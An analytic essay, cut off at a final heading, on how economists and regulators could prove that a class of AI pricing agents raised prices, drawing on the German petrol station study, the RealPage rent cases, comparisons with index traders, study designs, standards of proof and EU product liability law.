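Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred its adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. For example, a station that had changed its price four times a day for years and then switched to ten had probably installed the software. Most of these changes in behaviour came at about the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

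A station might also install software because nearby competition is changing, which could affect its profits even without the software. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the company's headquarters to predict adoption by each station, since a national chain's decision is less likely to depend on one competitor in one town. The method could still mislead if chains changed other things at the same time, such as their fuel contracts or pricing strategy.

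A 2020 version of the study by Assad and colleagues found that, in local markets with two petrol stations, margins did not change when only one station adopted pricing software but rose by 28% when both did. If the usual margin were 8 cents a litre, that increase would add about €1.12 to the price of 50 litres. Stations without local competitors did not gain from the software, though they should have if it raised margins simply by predicting demand better. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, say that the software may have weakened competition.

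Taking the software away from either station would remove the whole 28% rise, so the two stations' effects, like those of index traders and trend followers, cannot be added together.

The study is good evidence that a class of pricing programs did harm in one place, and it estimates how much. Unlike the experiments, it compares stations before and after they adopted the software. Some stations were probably misclassified, which would usually make the estimate too low. The study does not show how the software raised margins, because the researchers saw the prices but not the code. The programs may have learned to avoid price cuts, or their suppliers may have designed them to respond quickly to competitors.

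### The RealPage rent cases

RealPage is a US company whose software helps landlords set rents. Starting in late 2022, tenants sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, accusing them of using the software to raise rents together. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million in October 2026, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

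The settlements cover people who rented homes in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the defendants who settled also agreed to change their business practices. They deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

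Without knowing how strong the defendants thought the tenants' case was, an outsider cannot use the settlement to estimate how much the software raised rents. Leaving aside legal costs and the extra damages that US antitrust law allows, a defendant might pay $360 million to avoid either a 10% chance of losing $3.6 billion or a 90% chance of losing $400 million.

Law360 reports that other cases continue. The District of Columbia settled with two landlords for $9.3 million (*DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*), and a judge has since cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the District's lawsuit against RealPage and several landlords (*RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). RealPage also settled with the federal government, but a group of states argues that this does not end their own claims (*States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

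The tenants accused the companies of a conspiracy, which is a narrower claim than that landlords who used the software raised rents as a class. Keppo and colleagues note that the federal case targeted information sharing between competitors. Their experiment supports the theory behind that case, since prices rose by only 7% when one agent had less data than the other. But the experiment involved two simulated sellers, so it cannot show how much a tenant in Nashville overpaid.

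Comparing rents in buildings with and without the software would be more informative, though it could understate the software's effect. If high rents drive tenants out of buildings that use the software, those tenants may push up rents in nearby buildings that don't. Economists face the same problem when they compare Chicago wheat with Minneapolis wheat.

### How this compares with the evidence on food prices

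Researchers who simulate a market know the price that competition would produce, because they wrote the equations for demand and cost, and they can repeat the simulation hundreds of times. Economists studying wheat don't know the competitive price, and the 2008 food price spike happened only once.

Rerunning an agent helps less in a real market. Investigators could rerun an AI agent with the same information and see what it would have charged, but they could not rerun the customers and competitors who responded to its prices. There was a similar difficulty in the debate over index traders. Outsiders could work out index traders' purchases from their published rules, but it was hard to tell what farmers, millers and other traders would have done if index traders had bought less.

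Index traders' rules also changed little over the years, so data from 2004 could help explain how they behaved in 2008. But a company can change an AI agent's model or instructions overnight. Fish and colleagues found that altering a few words in the instructions changed prices substantially, although agents still tended to set high prices when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4. A finding about one group of agents may therefore apply to later groups, but the size of the effect may differ.

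The strongest results on AI pricing concern firms that set their own prices and have few competitors. Index traders accept the market price, and anyone who thinks wheat is too expensive can sell futures to them, an option drivers don't have at a petrol station. The petrol study is therefore a better guide to what could happen if a few supermarkets or grain buyers used similar pricing agents than to how AI traders would affect wheat futures prices.

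## Records and study designs that could settle a claim about AI agents

Economists could test how index traders affected crop prices because US brokers report large futures positions to the government every day. No one has a comparable record of what AI agents do in a market. Even with good records, comparing firms that use agents with firms that don't can miss the harm if the agents raise prices for customers of both. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying whole markets, but those studies cost more and are less precise.

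### The records behind the food price studies

Brokers and clearing firms file the daily reports, so the regulator does not depend on traders to report themselves. They report every customer whose position reaches a set level. The CFTC set this level at between 25 contracts in small markets and 3,000 in one interest rate contract. Small traders avoid the paperwork, and the reports still cover most of the market.

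A position does not show why the trader holds it, so the regulator also sorts traders into categories. Until 2007 the public reports had two main categories: "commercial" traders, who hedge a business risk, and everyone else. Before 1991 the commercial traders were firms that grew, processed or sold the goods, but then banks hedging index swaps joined them. In the CFTC's *Commission Actions in Response to the "Comprehensive Review"* (2006), a grain industry representative explains how this could mislead a farmer. The farmer sees commercial buying grow, takes it for demand from exporters and millers, and waits for a better price before hedging. If the buyers are banks, that demand never comes and the farmer ends up with a worse hedge.

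The regulator gave index traders their own category in January 2007, for 12 farm markets. According to Aulerich and colleagues, its staff identified these traders by looking for large long positions that changed the way an index would, reading the forms on which traders describe their business, and then interviewing the traders. Staff could do this only because they knew who held each position. The classification was still approximate, because staff counted all of an index trader's positions as index positions, including any held for other reasons.

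Gaps in the public data made any effect of index trading on prices harder to detect. According to the CFTC's *Commitments of Traders*, public figures on the older categories of trader go back to 1986, but those on index traders go back only to 2006. Index traders' share of the Chicago wheat market had already risen from 25% in 2003 to 55% in 2005, so the public figures missed the years when an effect should have been easiest to find. The figures were also weekly, which gave researchers a fifth as many observations as daily figures would have and hid any effect that came and went within the week.

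About 85% of index positions were in the commercial category, mostly held by banks hedging swaps with clients. The records also did not name those clients, so a researcher could not tell whether a change in a bank's position came from one large client or 200 small ones.

### What records of AI agents exist

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, propose three kinds of record-keeping and oversight. An identifier attached to an agent's actions would show that an agent is involved, and possibly which one and who runs it. Real-time monitoring would flag suspicious behaviour, such as many agents' prices moving together. Activity logs would record what an agent received and did, so investigators could reconstruct events.

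To study a class of pricing agents, researchers would need a record of each price with its time, the firm, the underlying model and its version, and the version of the instructions. They would need the instructions because small changes in wording have altered prices in experiments. They would also need prices from sellers without agents and from before agents became common. Without the earlier prices, they would have a gap like the one in economists' data on index traders before 2006.

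Identifiers that a website can check are still uncommon among AI agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined public information on 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. Seven published stable identifiers and network addresses. Six used identifiers like those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. For 21 of the 30, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or websites by default that they were dealing with an AI.

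Agents that identify themselves may also get worse service. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from 10,000 popular websites with the same software, changing only the name sent with each request. When the software was identified as ChatGPT's page reader, 21% of the sites refused the request and another 5% sent a different page. Only 0.5% refused when it was identified as Firefox. Proof of identity removes much of this penalty. A genuine AI page reader, working from its company's published address, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to an imitation using the same name. A rule requiring identification would therefore work better if it also made identities easy to verify. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes requiring agents to disclose whom they act for and platforms to disclose which agents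 they block and why.

Asking firms about their agents may not supply the missing information, because even honest answers to a regulator could be wrong. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) cites an industry survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish what their AI agents did from what people did.

Creating logs is easier than enforcing identifiers. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build agents to record their own activity automatically, which nobody can do with a human trader. But the company that runs the agent usually holds the log and decides how long to keep it. Chan and colleagues describe services that promise business customers no logging at all, and one that deletes its logs after 72 hours, long before an inquiry into two years of high prices would begin.

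Existing registers contain too little information to show what a class of agents does. The European Union's register lists certain high-risk AI systems and their providers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that it does not cover how systems behave in use and probably misses most agents, because they fall outside the high-risk categories. Using it to study agents would be like studying prices with a list of brokers but not their customers' positions. The paper also describes a proposal by Werbach to register each agent's function, the firm responsible for it, the data it can access and its degree of autonomy. Such a register would be closer to the futures regulator's trader categories.

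Incident databases are improving but serve a different purpose. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) adds details that general AI incident databases lack, such as how the agent was built, what went wrong and which controls were in place. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that nobody has settled which details a report must contain, or how to handle agents that operate across several legal systems. More fundamentally, an incident report begins with someone noticing a failure, and a customer who pays $110 instead of $100 won't notice the difference if every shop charges $110.

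Researchers also need access to the records. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommended identifiers that outside researchers could analyse, and suggested that governments work with developers to understand how agents behave. In the food-price debate, access to the daily futures records depended partly on individual officials. Aulerich and colleagues thank a former chief economist of the regulator and an official at the Department of Agriculture for helping them get the data. If at least two independent teams had the same records, one could check the other's results.

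### When the comparison group is affected too

Suppose that 60% of the sellers in one market use pricing agents and that every seller there charges 110. In a similar market without agents, every seller charges 100.

| | Sellers with agents | Sellers without agents |
|---|---|---|
| Market where 60% use agents | 110 | 110 |
| Market without agents | – | 100 |

Comparing sellers with and without agents in the first market shows no effect, even though comparing the two markets shows that prices are 10% higher with agents. The sellers without agents charge 110 because their competitors do, so their prices do not show what they would charge if no seller used agents. This problem, called interference, also weakened the comparisons between wheat exchanges.

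The problem is familiar from medicine. Jones (2019) cites a study of deworming treatment for children in Kenyan villages. Treated children passed on fewer worms, so untreated children had fewer too, and comparing the two groups would have understated the benefit.

Interference can also make an effect look too large. Suppose two sellers have 100 customers each, and one starts using an agent that takes 10 customers from the other. The first now has 110 customers and the second has 90, a difference of 20, but the total is still 200. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) cites a simulation in which experiments of this kind overstated the true effect by more than 100%.

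An ordinary randomized trial, which randomly chooses who gets an agent, does not settle a claim about agents as a class. Such a claim concerns the difference between a market where everyone has an agent and one where nobody does. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2021) divides the effect into two parts. The direct effect, which is all an ordinary trial measures, is what changes for users while market prices stay the same. The indirect effect is what changes for everyone because prices move.

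Suppose agents would lead grain buyers to want 6% more grain at any given price, and each 1% rise in price closes 3 percentage points of the gap between supply and demand. If all buyers had agents, the price would rise by about 2%. If a trial gave agents to half of them, the price would rise by about 1%, but both halves would pay the increase. Comparing the two halves would therefore show that buyers with agents order more, but not that agents raised the price.

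### Why the usual formula for attributable harm fails

Public health researchers have a standard formula for the share of a disease that would disappear without a particular cause. Levin introduced it for smoking and lung cancer:

share attributable = *p*(*RR* − 1) ÷ [1 + *p*(*RR* − 1)]

Here *p* is the share of the population exposed to the cause, and *RR*, the relative risk, is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. If 20% of people smoke and smokers are ten times as likely to get the disease, the formula gives 1.8 ÷ 2.8, or 64%.

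An oversight body might apply the same formula to prices, with *RR* as the average price charged by sellers with agents divided by the average charged by the others. In the example, *p* is 0.6 and *RR* is 110 ÷ 110 = 1, so the formula attributes nothing to the agents.

The formula is still wrong when *RR* comes from the comparison between markets. *RR* is then 1.10, and the formula gives 0.06 ÷ 1.06, or 5.7%, whereas the correct share is (110 − 100) ÷ 110, or 9.1%. The result is too low because the formula assumes that agents don't affect the prices charged by the 40% of sellers without them. That assumption is false, though a similar one is nearly true for lung cancer, since one person's smoking has little effect on most other people's risk.

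Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin’s population attributable fraction*, show that Levin's formula can give the wrong answer even without interference. In their hypothetical example, people with high blood pressure also exercise less, which separately raises their risk of disease. The formula attributes 18.4% of the disease to blood pressure, but the correct figure is 20%. A similar error could occur if firms adopted pricing agents mainly in cities where rents were already rising. A corrected version of the formula adjusts for the other cause, but it still assumes that removing the exposure would change nothing for the unexposed. An oversight body should therefore directly estimate what the price would have been without the agents and subtract that from the actual price.

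### Staggered releases and random pauses

One way to estimate that price is to introduce agents in some regions before others, in random order, and compare price changes in regions that have agents with those in regions still waiting. Every seller in a region faces the same conditions, so the effects sellers have on one another within a region don't bias the comparison.

Effects in one region can still spill into others. A supermarket chain may set one price for the whole country, and customers may shop in the next town. Larger regions reduce the problem, but according to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026), some spillover typically remains. The paper cites work at Airbnb in which grouping reduced the bias by 20% or more, so as much as 80% could remain. Regional comparisons suit petrol, rents and groceries better than wheat futures, because traders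 everywhere use the same Chicago price.

A regulator can also restrict agents at random. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried this with a rule that limited short selling, the sale of borrowed shares. In July 2004, the SEC announced that it would suspend the rule for a third of the companies in an index of 3,000, according to *The SEC’s Short-Sale Experiment* (2025). The case shows that a financial regulator can run a large randomized trial.

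It also shows how such a trial can mislead. The commission abolished the rule for all shares in 2007. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2020), in *Potential pilot problems*, found that short sellers then became much more aggressive even in shares that the trial had already exempted. The trial had missed this effect, which appeared only when the rule changed for everyone. Jones suggests this happened because many strategies require selling a whole list of shares at once, and during the trial the rule still covered about two-thirds of the list.

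Pausing agents for a random third of the products in a shop could fail in the same way if the agents set prices for all the products together. Pausing every agent in a market for randomly chosen weeks would be better. The pauses would have to be long enough for people to set new prices, because managers might otherwise leave the agents' last prices in place. Firms would lose the use of their agents during the pauses. They would also know that a trial was under way, and a firm that wants to keep its agents has a reason to charge less while they are running. *The role of pilot studies in financial regulation* lists the lack of blinding and the cost among the weaknesses of regulatory trials.

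Munro and colleagues propose a method that leaves the market running. The operator of an online marketplace adds small random fees or discounts for individual buyers and sellers and measures how much each responds. Combined with a randomized trial of the agents, these measurements give an estimate of how far the agents move the market price. But the method assumes many traders who affect one another only through that price. It would suit a large grain marketplace, but not two petrol stations that respond to each other's price changes.

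### Markets with different shares of agents

Researchers can compare markets where many sellers use agents with markets where few do, instead of running experiments. The study of German petrol stations did this and found higher margins in two-station markets only when both stations used the software. The effect may appear only above a certain share of sellers using agents, so a comparison needs markets with several different shares.

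Comparing markets where sellers use agents with markets where they don't is the cheapest design if adoption records exist. No such records existed for the petrol stations. The main problem is that these markets also differ in other ways. Sellers may adopt agents where demand is growing, and prices would probably rise there anyway. Comparing each market with its own past removes differences that stay the same over time, but not those that begin when sellers adopt agents.

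### Outages

When a widely used AI service fails without warning, all its users lose it at once. Nobody chose the moment to influence prices, and no remaining users of that service can affect the rest of the market. An outage could also stop many different agents together, because nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) tests whether sharing a model makes traders act alike, using 21 complete ChatGPT outages that overlapped with US share trading in 2023 and 2024. For 2,340 companies' shares, it compares each five-minute interval during an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. The traders using ChatGPT were mostly people consulting it, not agents placing their own orders.

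During ChatGPT outages, small investors traded 5.6% less. Share prices also moved together less. The largest common pattern explained 11.4% of price movements across the market during outages, compared with 17.0% at other times. The volatility common to all shares was 27.5% lower. He concludes that ChatGPT leads investors towards the same beliefs and makes them overreact together.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, also studied ChatGPT outages and reached a more favourable conclusion. They too found less trading and smaller price swings during the outages, but took this as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading. They found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run.

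Both explanations fit a fall in volume and volatility. To tell them apart, He checked whether prices later reversed, as they should after an overreaction. She found signs of reversals after selling, but her main estimates for selling are significant only at the 10% level. The outages are good evidence that ChatGPT changed how people traded, but much weaker evidence that the change did harm.

Outages also end too soon to reveal slow effects. Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which began on 31 March 2023, lasted longer. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened for Italian shares during the ban, whereas in He's study it narrowed slightly during outages. One possible reason for the difference is that the ban also affected the supply of information, since analysts in Italy published fewer forecasts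 than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

The study of ChatGPT outages had no data on what investors asked ChatGPT or which accounts used it. Some investors may also have switched to another AI service during the outages, which would make the study's estimates too low. Activity logs would fill these gaps. Regulators could prepare now by requiring providers to record exact outage times and the business customers affected.

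### Replaying a market

Some markets set prices by written rules, so a computer can rerun a sale with different bids. Suppose five buyers bid for three equal lots of grain, and all the winners pay the highest losing bid. The bids are $6.40, $6.30, $6.20, $6.10 and $6.00 a bushel, so the price is $6.10. Agents made the bids of $6.30 and $6.20. If records show that similar buyers without agents would have bid $6.05 and $5.95, rerunning the sale with those two bids instead gives a price of $6.00, which means the agents raised the price by 10 cents.

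*Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets* (Munro, 2025) develops a statistical version of this idea for auctions and for systems that assign people to places, such as school places. The method estimates what would happen if everyone or no one received a treatment by rerunning the market's rules on recorded data, with some participants given more weight than others. When Munro applied it to school choice in Chile, spillovers reduced the effect that giving families information had on inequality.

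Once someone has recorded every bid, it is easy to replay the market without the agents' bids. But a replay assumes that the other buyers would have bid the same without the agents. That is plausible in a single sealed auction, where nobody sees the other bids, but much less so in a market that runs every day, where people learn from past prices and change their behaviour. Researchers could add simulated buyers who respond to these changes, but the result would then depend on how they programmed those buyers.

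### Comparing the designs

| Design | Main cost | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered release by region | Delays the agents; few regions to compare | Prices in one region affect another |
| Random pauses or limits | Firms lose the use of their agents | Effects outlast the pause, or firms behave differently during the trial |
| Small random fees | The marketplace operator has to take part | Sellers respond to one another directly |
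| Markets with different agent shares | Needs adoption records | Something else changed where agents arrived |
| Outages | Researchers have to wait for one | Too short for slow effects; users switch services |
| Replay | Needs every bid or order | People would have behaved differently without the agents |

The designs have different weaknesses, so a finding is much more convincing when two designs support it than when one design is repeated. For grocery prices, a regulator might first study a staggered release of the agents, then check whether data from outages support the same conclusion.

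### Stating the smallest detectable harm in advance

Studies of whole markets have fewer observations than they appear to. Suppose agents arrive in 10 regions while another 10 wait. There may be millions of sales, but the study has only 20 regions to compare. If price changes typically vary by 4% between regions for other reasons, the standard error of the comparison is

4% × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 1.8%

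By the rule used earlier for daily crop prices, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 2.8 times that, or about 5%. It would almost certainly detect the 10% rise in the example above, but would detect a 2% rise only about one time in five. It would need about 125 regions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% rise.

An oversight body should require researchers to publish, before they see the results, the smallest price rise their study can reliably detect, along with the price they will measure, the period and the comparison. If a study that can detect only a 5% rise then finds nothing, readers will know that it could easily have missed a 2% rise. The body should also decide beforehand which harms matter. A 2% rise in food prices costs a family that spends half its income on food 1% of that income, so a study that can't detect a rise that small may not be good enough.

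### Privacy, trade secrets and hidden agents

Records of an agent's actions often reveal details of a person's life, since the agent may book the person's travel or read their email. Chan and colleagues suggest giving each investigator only as much detail as the task requires. A study of average prices can use totals, while an inquiry into one firm may need names. They cite the US futures regulator, which collects identifying information only for traders above a threshold. A similar threshold for pricing agents could cover large sellers and exclude household shopping agents.

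Firms will also object that detailed records reveal their strategies. ISDA, the trade group that later sued over position limits, argued in 2006 against publishing separate figures for index traders, saying that speculators would work out the banks' positions and trade ahead of them. The regulator published the figures anyway, and it already withheld data for any market with fewer than 20 large traders. Publishing data on pricing agents requires more caution, because releasing their prices quickly could help them respond to each other's price cuts and keep prices high. A regulator could give researchers the full data under a confidentiality agreement and publish only delayed totals.

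Hidden agents are harder to deal with. Suppose the market that seemed to have no agents actually has 30%, and their effect is proportional to their share. Its sellers would then charge 105 instead of 100, and comparing it with the first market would show a rise of 4.8% instead of 10%. Random pauses have a similar weakness, because a hidden agent can ignore the order to stop. Outages avoid this problem, because an agent stops when its model stops, whether or not its owner has declared it.

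A firm that runs a downloadable model on its own computers is also unaffected by outages at AI providers, and no outside company holds its logs. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could notice very large deployments, but that would not reveal a small firm running one pricing agent on its own machine.

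## What standard of proof should an oversight body use?

Even a careful study of AI agents will often leave room for doubt. Suppose researchers estimate that pricing agents raised grocery prices by 4%, but their data are also consistent with no rise. Whether that is enough evidence depends on what an oversight body wants to do with it. If the agents are harmless, requiring firms to hand over records wastes some staff time, restricting the agents takes a useful tool away from every firm that has one, and ordering compensation for customers makes firms pay for harm they did not cause.

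*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists access to AI models, the power to stop them, and liability as separate gaps in UK regulation. An oversight body could reasonably ask for different evidence for each.

### Whether agents can cause harm and whether they did

Lawyers distinguish between general causation (something can cause a type of harm) and specific causation (it did so in a particular case). Experiments with language models show that pricing agents can keep prices high in a simulated market, but not that they have done so in any supermarket. The study of German petrol stations is closer to proof of specific causation, because it measured margins at real stations. Economists have shown that index traders' orders can move futures prices briefly, but not that those orders caused the 2008 peak.

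With diseases, the step from general to specific causation is often the hard one. Suppose a chemical raises the yearly risk of an illness from 10 in 100,000 to 15 in 100,000. Of every 15 exposed people who fall ill, 10 would have fallen ill anyway. In the simplest case, the chance that the chemical caused a particular patient's illness is

(relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk = (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 33%

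The chance that a chemical caused a particular person's illness exceeds 50% only if the chemical more than doubles the risk. It is easier to identify who was harmed by a general price rise. If agents raise the price in every shop from 100 to 110, every customer pays 10 too much. The hard part is showing that the agents caused the rise.

In a 1965 lecture, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for judging whether an association between an exposure and a disease is causal: the strength of the association, its consistency across studies, its specificity, its timing, whether more exposure brings more disease, plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experimental evidence, and analogy with known causes. He did not treat them as a checklist, and thought none could settle the question alone.

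Several of these considerations count against the Masters hypothesis. Index traders bought most of their wheat contracts too early to explain the price rises, and the Minneapolis market showed that more exposure did not bring larger rises. The petrol station study does better on timing and exposure, and its results match those of experiments on pairs of pricing programs. But it covers only one product in one country, so consistency is still largely untested.

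Hill also argued that the evidence needed depends on the action. He thought slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness in pregnancy, but that making people give up cigarettes or foods they enjoy would require very strong evidence.

### More likely than not

In most civil cases, American and British courts ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. A claim can meet that standard even if the estimate supporting it is not statistically significant.

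Suppose the estimated price rise is 4%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, so it is not statistically significant. The probability that the agents raised prices also depends on what the oversight body believed before the study. The table compares two starting points. In one, the body considered every size of effect equally plausible. In the other, earlier evidence had convinced it that the effect was probably small, with a 95% chance of being between about −4% and +4%.

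| Belief before the study | Chance of any price rise | Chance of a rise above 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Every effect equally plausible | 79% | 66% |
| Effect probably small | 62% | 22% |

Some price rise is more likely than not under both starting assumptions, but a rise above 2% passes the test only under the first. The starting assumption decides the outcome when the data are weak, as does the choice of null hypothesis. The body should therefore publish its starting assumption in advance too, or each side can choose the one that suits it.

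### Market-share liability

A court faces a different problem when it knows that a group of firms caused harm but cannot tell which firm harmed the claimant. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, while pregnant, and Sindell later developed a tumour. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not find out which had made her mother's pills.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a plaintiff sue without identifying which company had made the pills that allegedly injured her, if the companies she sued had together sold a substantial share of the drug. Each company then had to pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved it had not made those pills. If damages came to $1 million, a company with 20% of the market would pay $200,000.

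Market-share liability could help divide the cost of harm caused by a class of agents. In the earlier example, 100 equal index funds together raise the price of wheat by 50 cents, but their separate effects add up to a dollar. Under market-share liability, each fund would pay for half a cent of the increase, so the total payments would match the actual harm.

But the method only divides harm that someone has already proved. In Sindell, the difficulty was identifying the manufacturer. With AI agents, it may be hard to show that the agents raised prices, even if it is easy to list the firms that use them. Market shares are also a poor way to divide responsibility between different classes. If index traders start a price rise and trend followers enlarge it, their shares of trading do not show how much each contributed.

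### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle allows governments to act before the science is settled. In the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Campaigners have applied the same reasoning to food speculation.

Under the precautionary principle, an oversight body can act without full certainty, but the principle doesn't set another standard of proof. A 1% chance of serious harm and a 60% chance both fall short of certainty, but few people would respond to them in the same way. Precaution can also support arguments for or against acting. If limits on index funds made hedging more expensive for farmers, a cautious regulator would have to consider that too. The condition that measures be cost-effective helps, because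 regulators must then compare the cost of a measure with the harm it is likely to prevent.

### Presumptions in the EU's new liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation without showing that the manufacturer was careless. It replaces a 1985 law and explicitly includes software. According to its preamble, courts should treat companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. The full preamble appears in an earlier version of the directive, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024).

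The new rules apply to products put on the EU market from 9 December 2026. Member states have to write them into national law by that date, but not all will be ready. Germany published its law on 27 October, while Austria had no government bill in parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The old rules still cover products sold earlier, although a software update that substantially changes a product can bring it under the new ones.

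Claimants normally have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in several situations:

| What the claimant shows | What the court does |
|---|---|
| The claim is plausible | Orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence |
| The manufacturer failed to disclose it | Presumes that the product was defective |
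| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Presumes that the defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Presumes whichever of them the claimant could not prove |

The manufacturer can challenge any of these presumptions with evidence. The last one matters most for AI. According to the preamble, national courts often require "a high degree of probability", which could make it impossible to win a case that depends on the inner workings of an AI system. Claimants do not have to explain those workings to show that proof is too difficult. Courts should also presume a defect if a product cannot keep the logs that the law requires, so a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by leaving out the logging.

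European courts have accepted some evidence about groups. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 case in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pacemaker or implanted defibrillator could count as defective if it came from a product group that failed unusually often, even without proof that the individual device was faulty. In a 2017 vaccine injury case, the court allowed national judges to infer causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus.

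The directive would still do little for people who paid too much for food. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. Pure economic loss, which is money lost without any such damage, does not by itself lead to liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports, for example, that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who gave an AI agent their login details would bear any losses. The directive would not help them recover the money.

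Some harms by a class of agents could be of a kind that the directive covers, such as damage to property. For example, thousands of household agents might all switch on the heating when electricity becomes cheap, causing a power surge that destroys a family's fridge. The family would still have to show that an agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and each agent may have worked exactly as its maker intended.

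A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect, unless national law removes this defence. The defence might apply to harm that appears only when many agents interact, since tests of one agent would miss it. Published experiments on interacting agents make the defence harder to use.

Other laws could still cover lost money. The tenants in the RealPage cases, for example, used US antitrust law, but they had to allege a conspiracy. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argues that the EU's AI Act is enough. New rules would help people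 who overpaid only if those rules covered lost money.

### Weighing the harm against the cost

An oversight body deciding whether to restrict a class of agents does not have to choose between certainty and a fixed 50%. It can calculate how likely the harm must be for a measure to be worthwhile. The basic rule is to act when

probability that the agents cause the harm × harm avoided > cost of the measure

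Suppose agents may be causing $10 billion of harm. A measure would remove a fifth of it, or $2 billion, and would cost $0.5 billion. The measure is worthwhile if the probability is above

0.5 ÷ 2 = 25%

The calculation counts only the harm that the measure would prevent. A limit that prevented just a twentieth of the harm at the same cost would not be worthwhile, however strong the evidence. If the harm were equally likely to be $2 billion or $10 billion, the average would be $6 billion and the threshold would rise to about 42%.

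Besides acting now or never, the body can wait for better data. Suppose the $10 billion of harm would occur evenly over five years, and the measure would prevent $400 million of harm a year at a cost of $100 million a year. After one year, the body will know from new data whether the agents are responsible. If they are not, it can lift a reversible measure after losing $100 million, whereas an irreversible one would cost the full $500 million.

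Waiting has a cost too. If the agents are harmful, every year's delay loses a net benefit of $300 million. The loss is larger if the measure works less well later, perhaps because shops have dismissed the staff who used to set prices. The table shows how likely the harm must be for acting now to be better than waiting a year:

| | Measure works equally well after a year | Measure works half as well after a year |
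|---|---|---|
| Body can lift the measure | 25% | 8% |
| Body cannot lift the measure | 63% | 31% |

For the bottom left figure, acting now instead of waiting gains $300 million if the agents are harmful and loses $500 million if they are harmless, so the threshold is 500 ÷ (300 + 500), or about 63%.

Waiting is useful only if better data will arrive. Random pauses in the agents' work could produce that data while also reducing the harm. Suppose such pauses cost as much and prevented as much harm as the measure in the example, and were the only way to learn whether the agents are harmful. They would cost $100 million if the agents were harmless and save $1.5 billion if the agents were harmful and the body kept the measure, so they would be worthwhile even if the probability that the agents are harmful were only about 6%.

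The same reasoning shows how much the data are worth. Suppose the body thinks there is a 20% chance that the agents are harmful. That is below the basic threshold of 25%, so it would do nothing without more evidence. If it could learn the truth before deciding, it would have a 20% chance of saving $1.5 billion, so the information would be worth up to $300 million.

Real studies are sometimes wrong, so their results are worth less than those of a perfect study. A study with an 80% chance of detecting real harm and a 5% chance of a false alarm would provide information worth $220 million. If the records and the study cost $20 million, requiring them would be worthwhile even if the chance of harm were only about 4%.

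These thresholds are only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate them. Nobody can look up the probability that a new class of agents is harmful, and an official could choose a number to justify a decision already made. The basic rule also gives a dollar lost by a software company the same weight as a dollar lost by a family that can barely afford food. If the body gave the family's losses twice as much weight, the 25% threshold would fall to 12.5%. The rule is most useful for showing which assumptions would change the decision.

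### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

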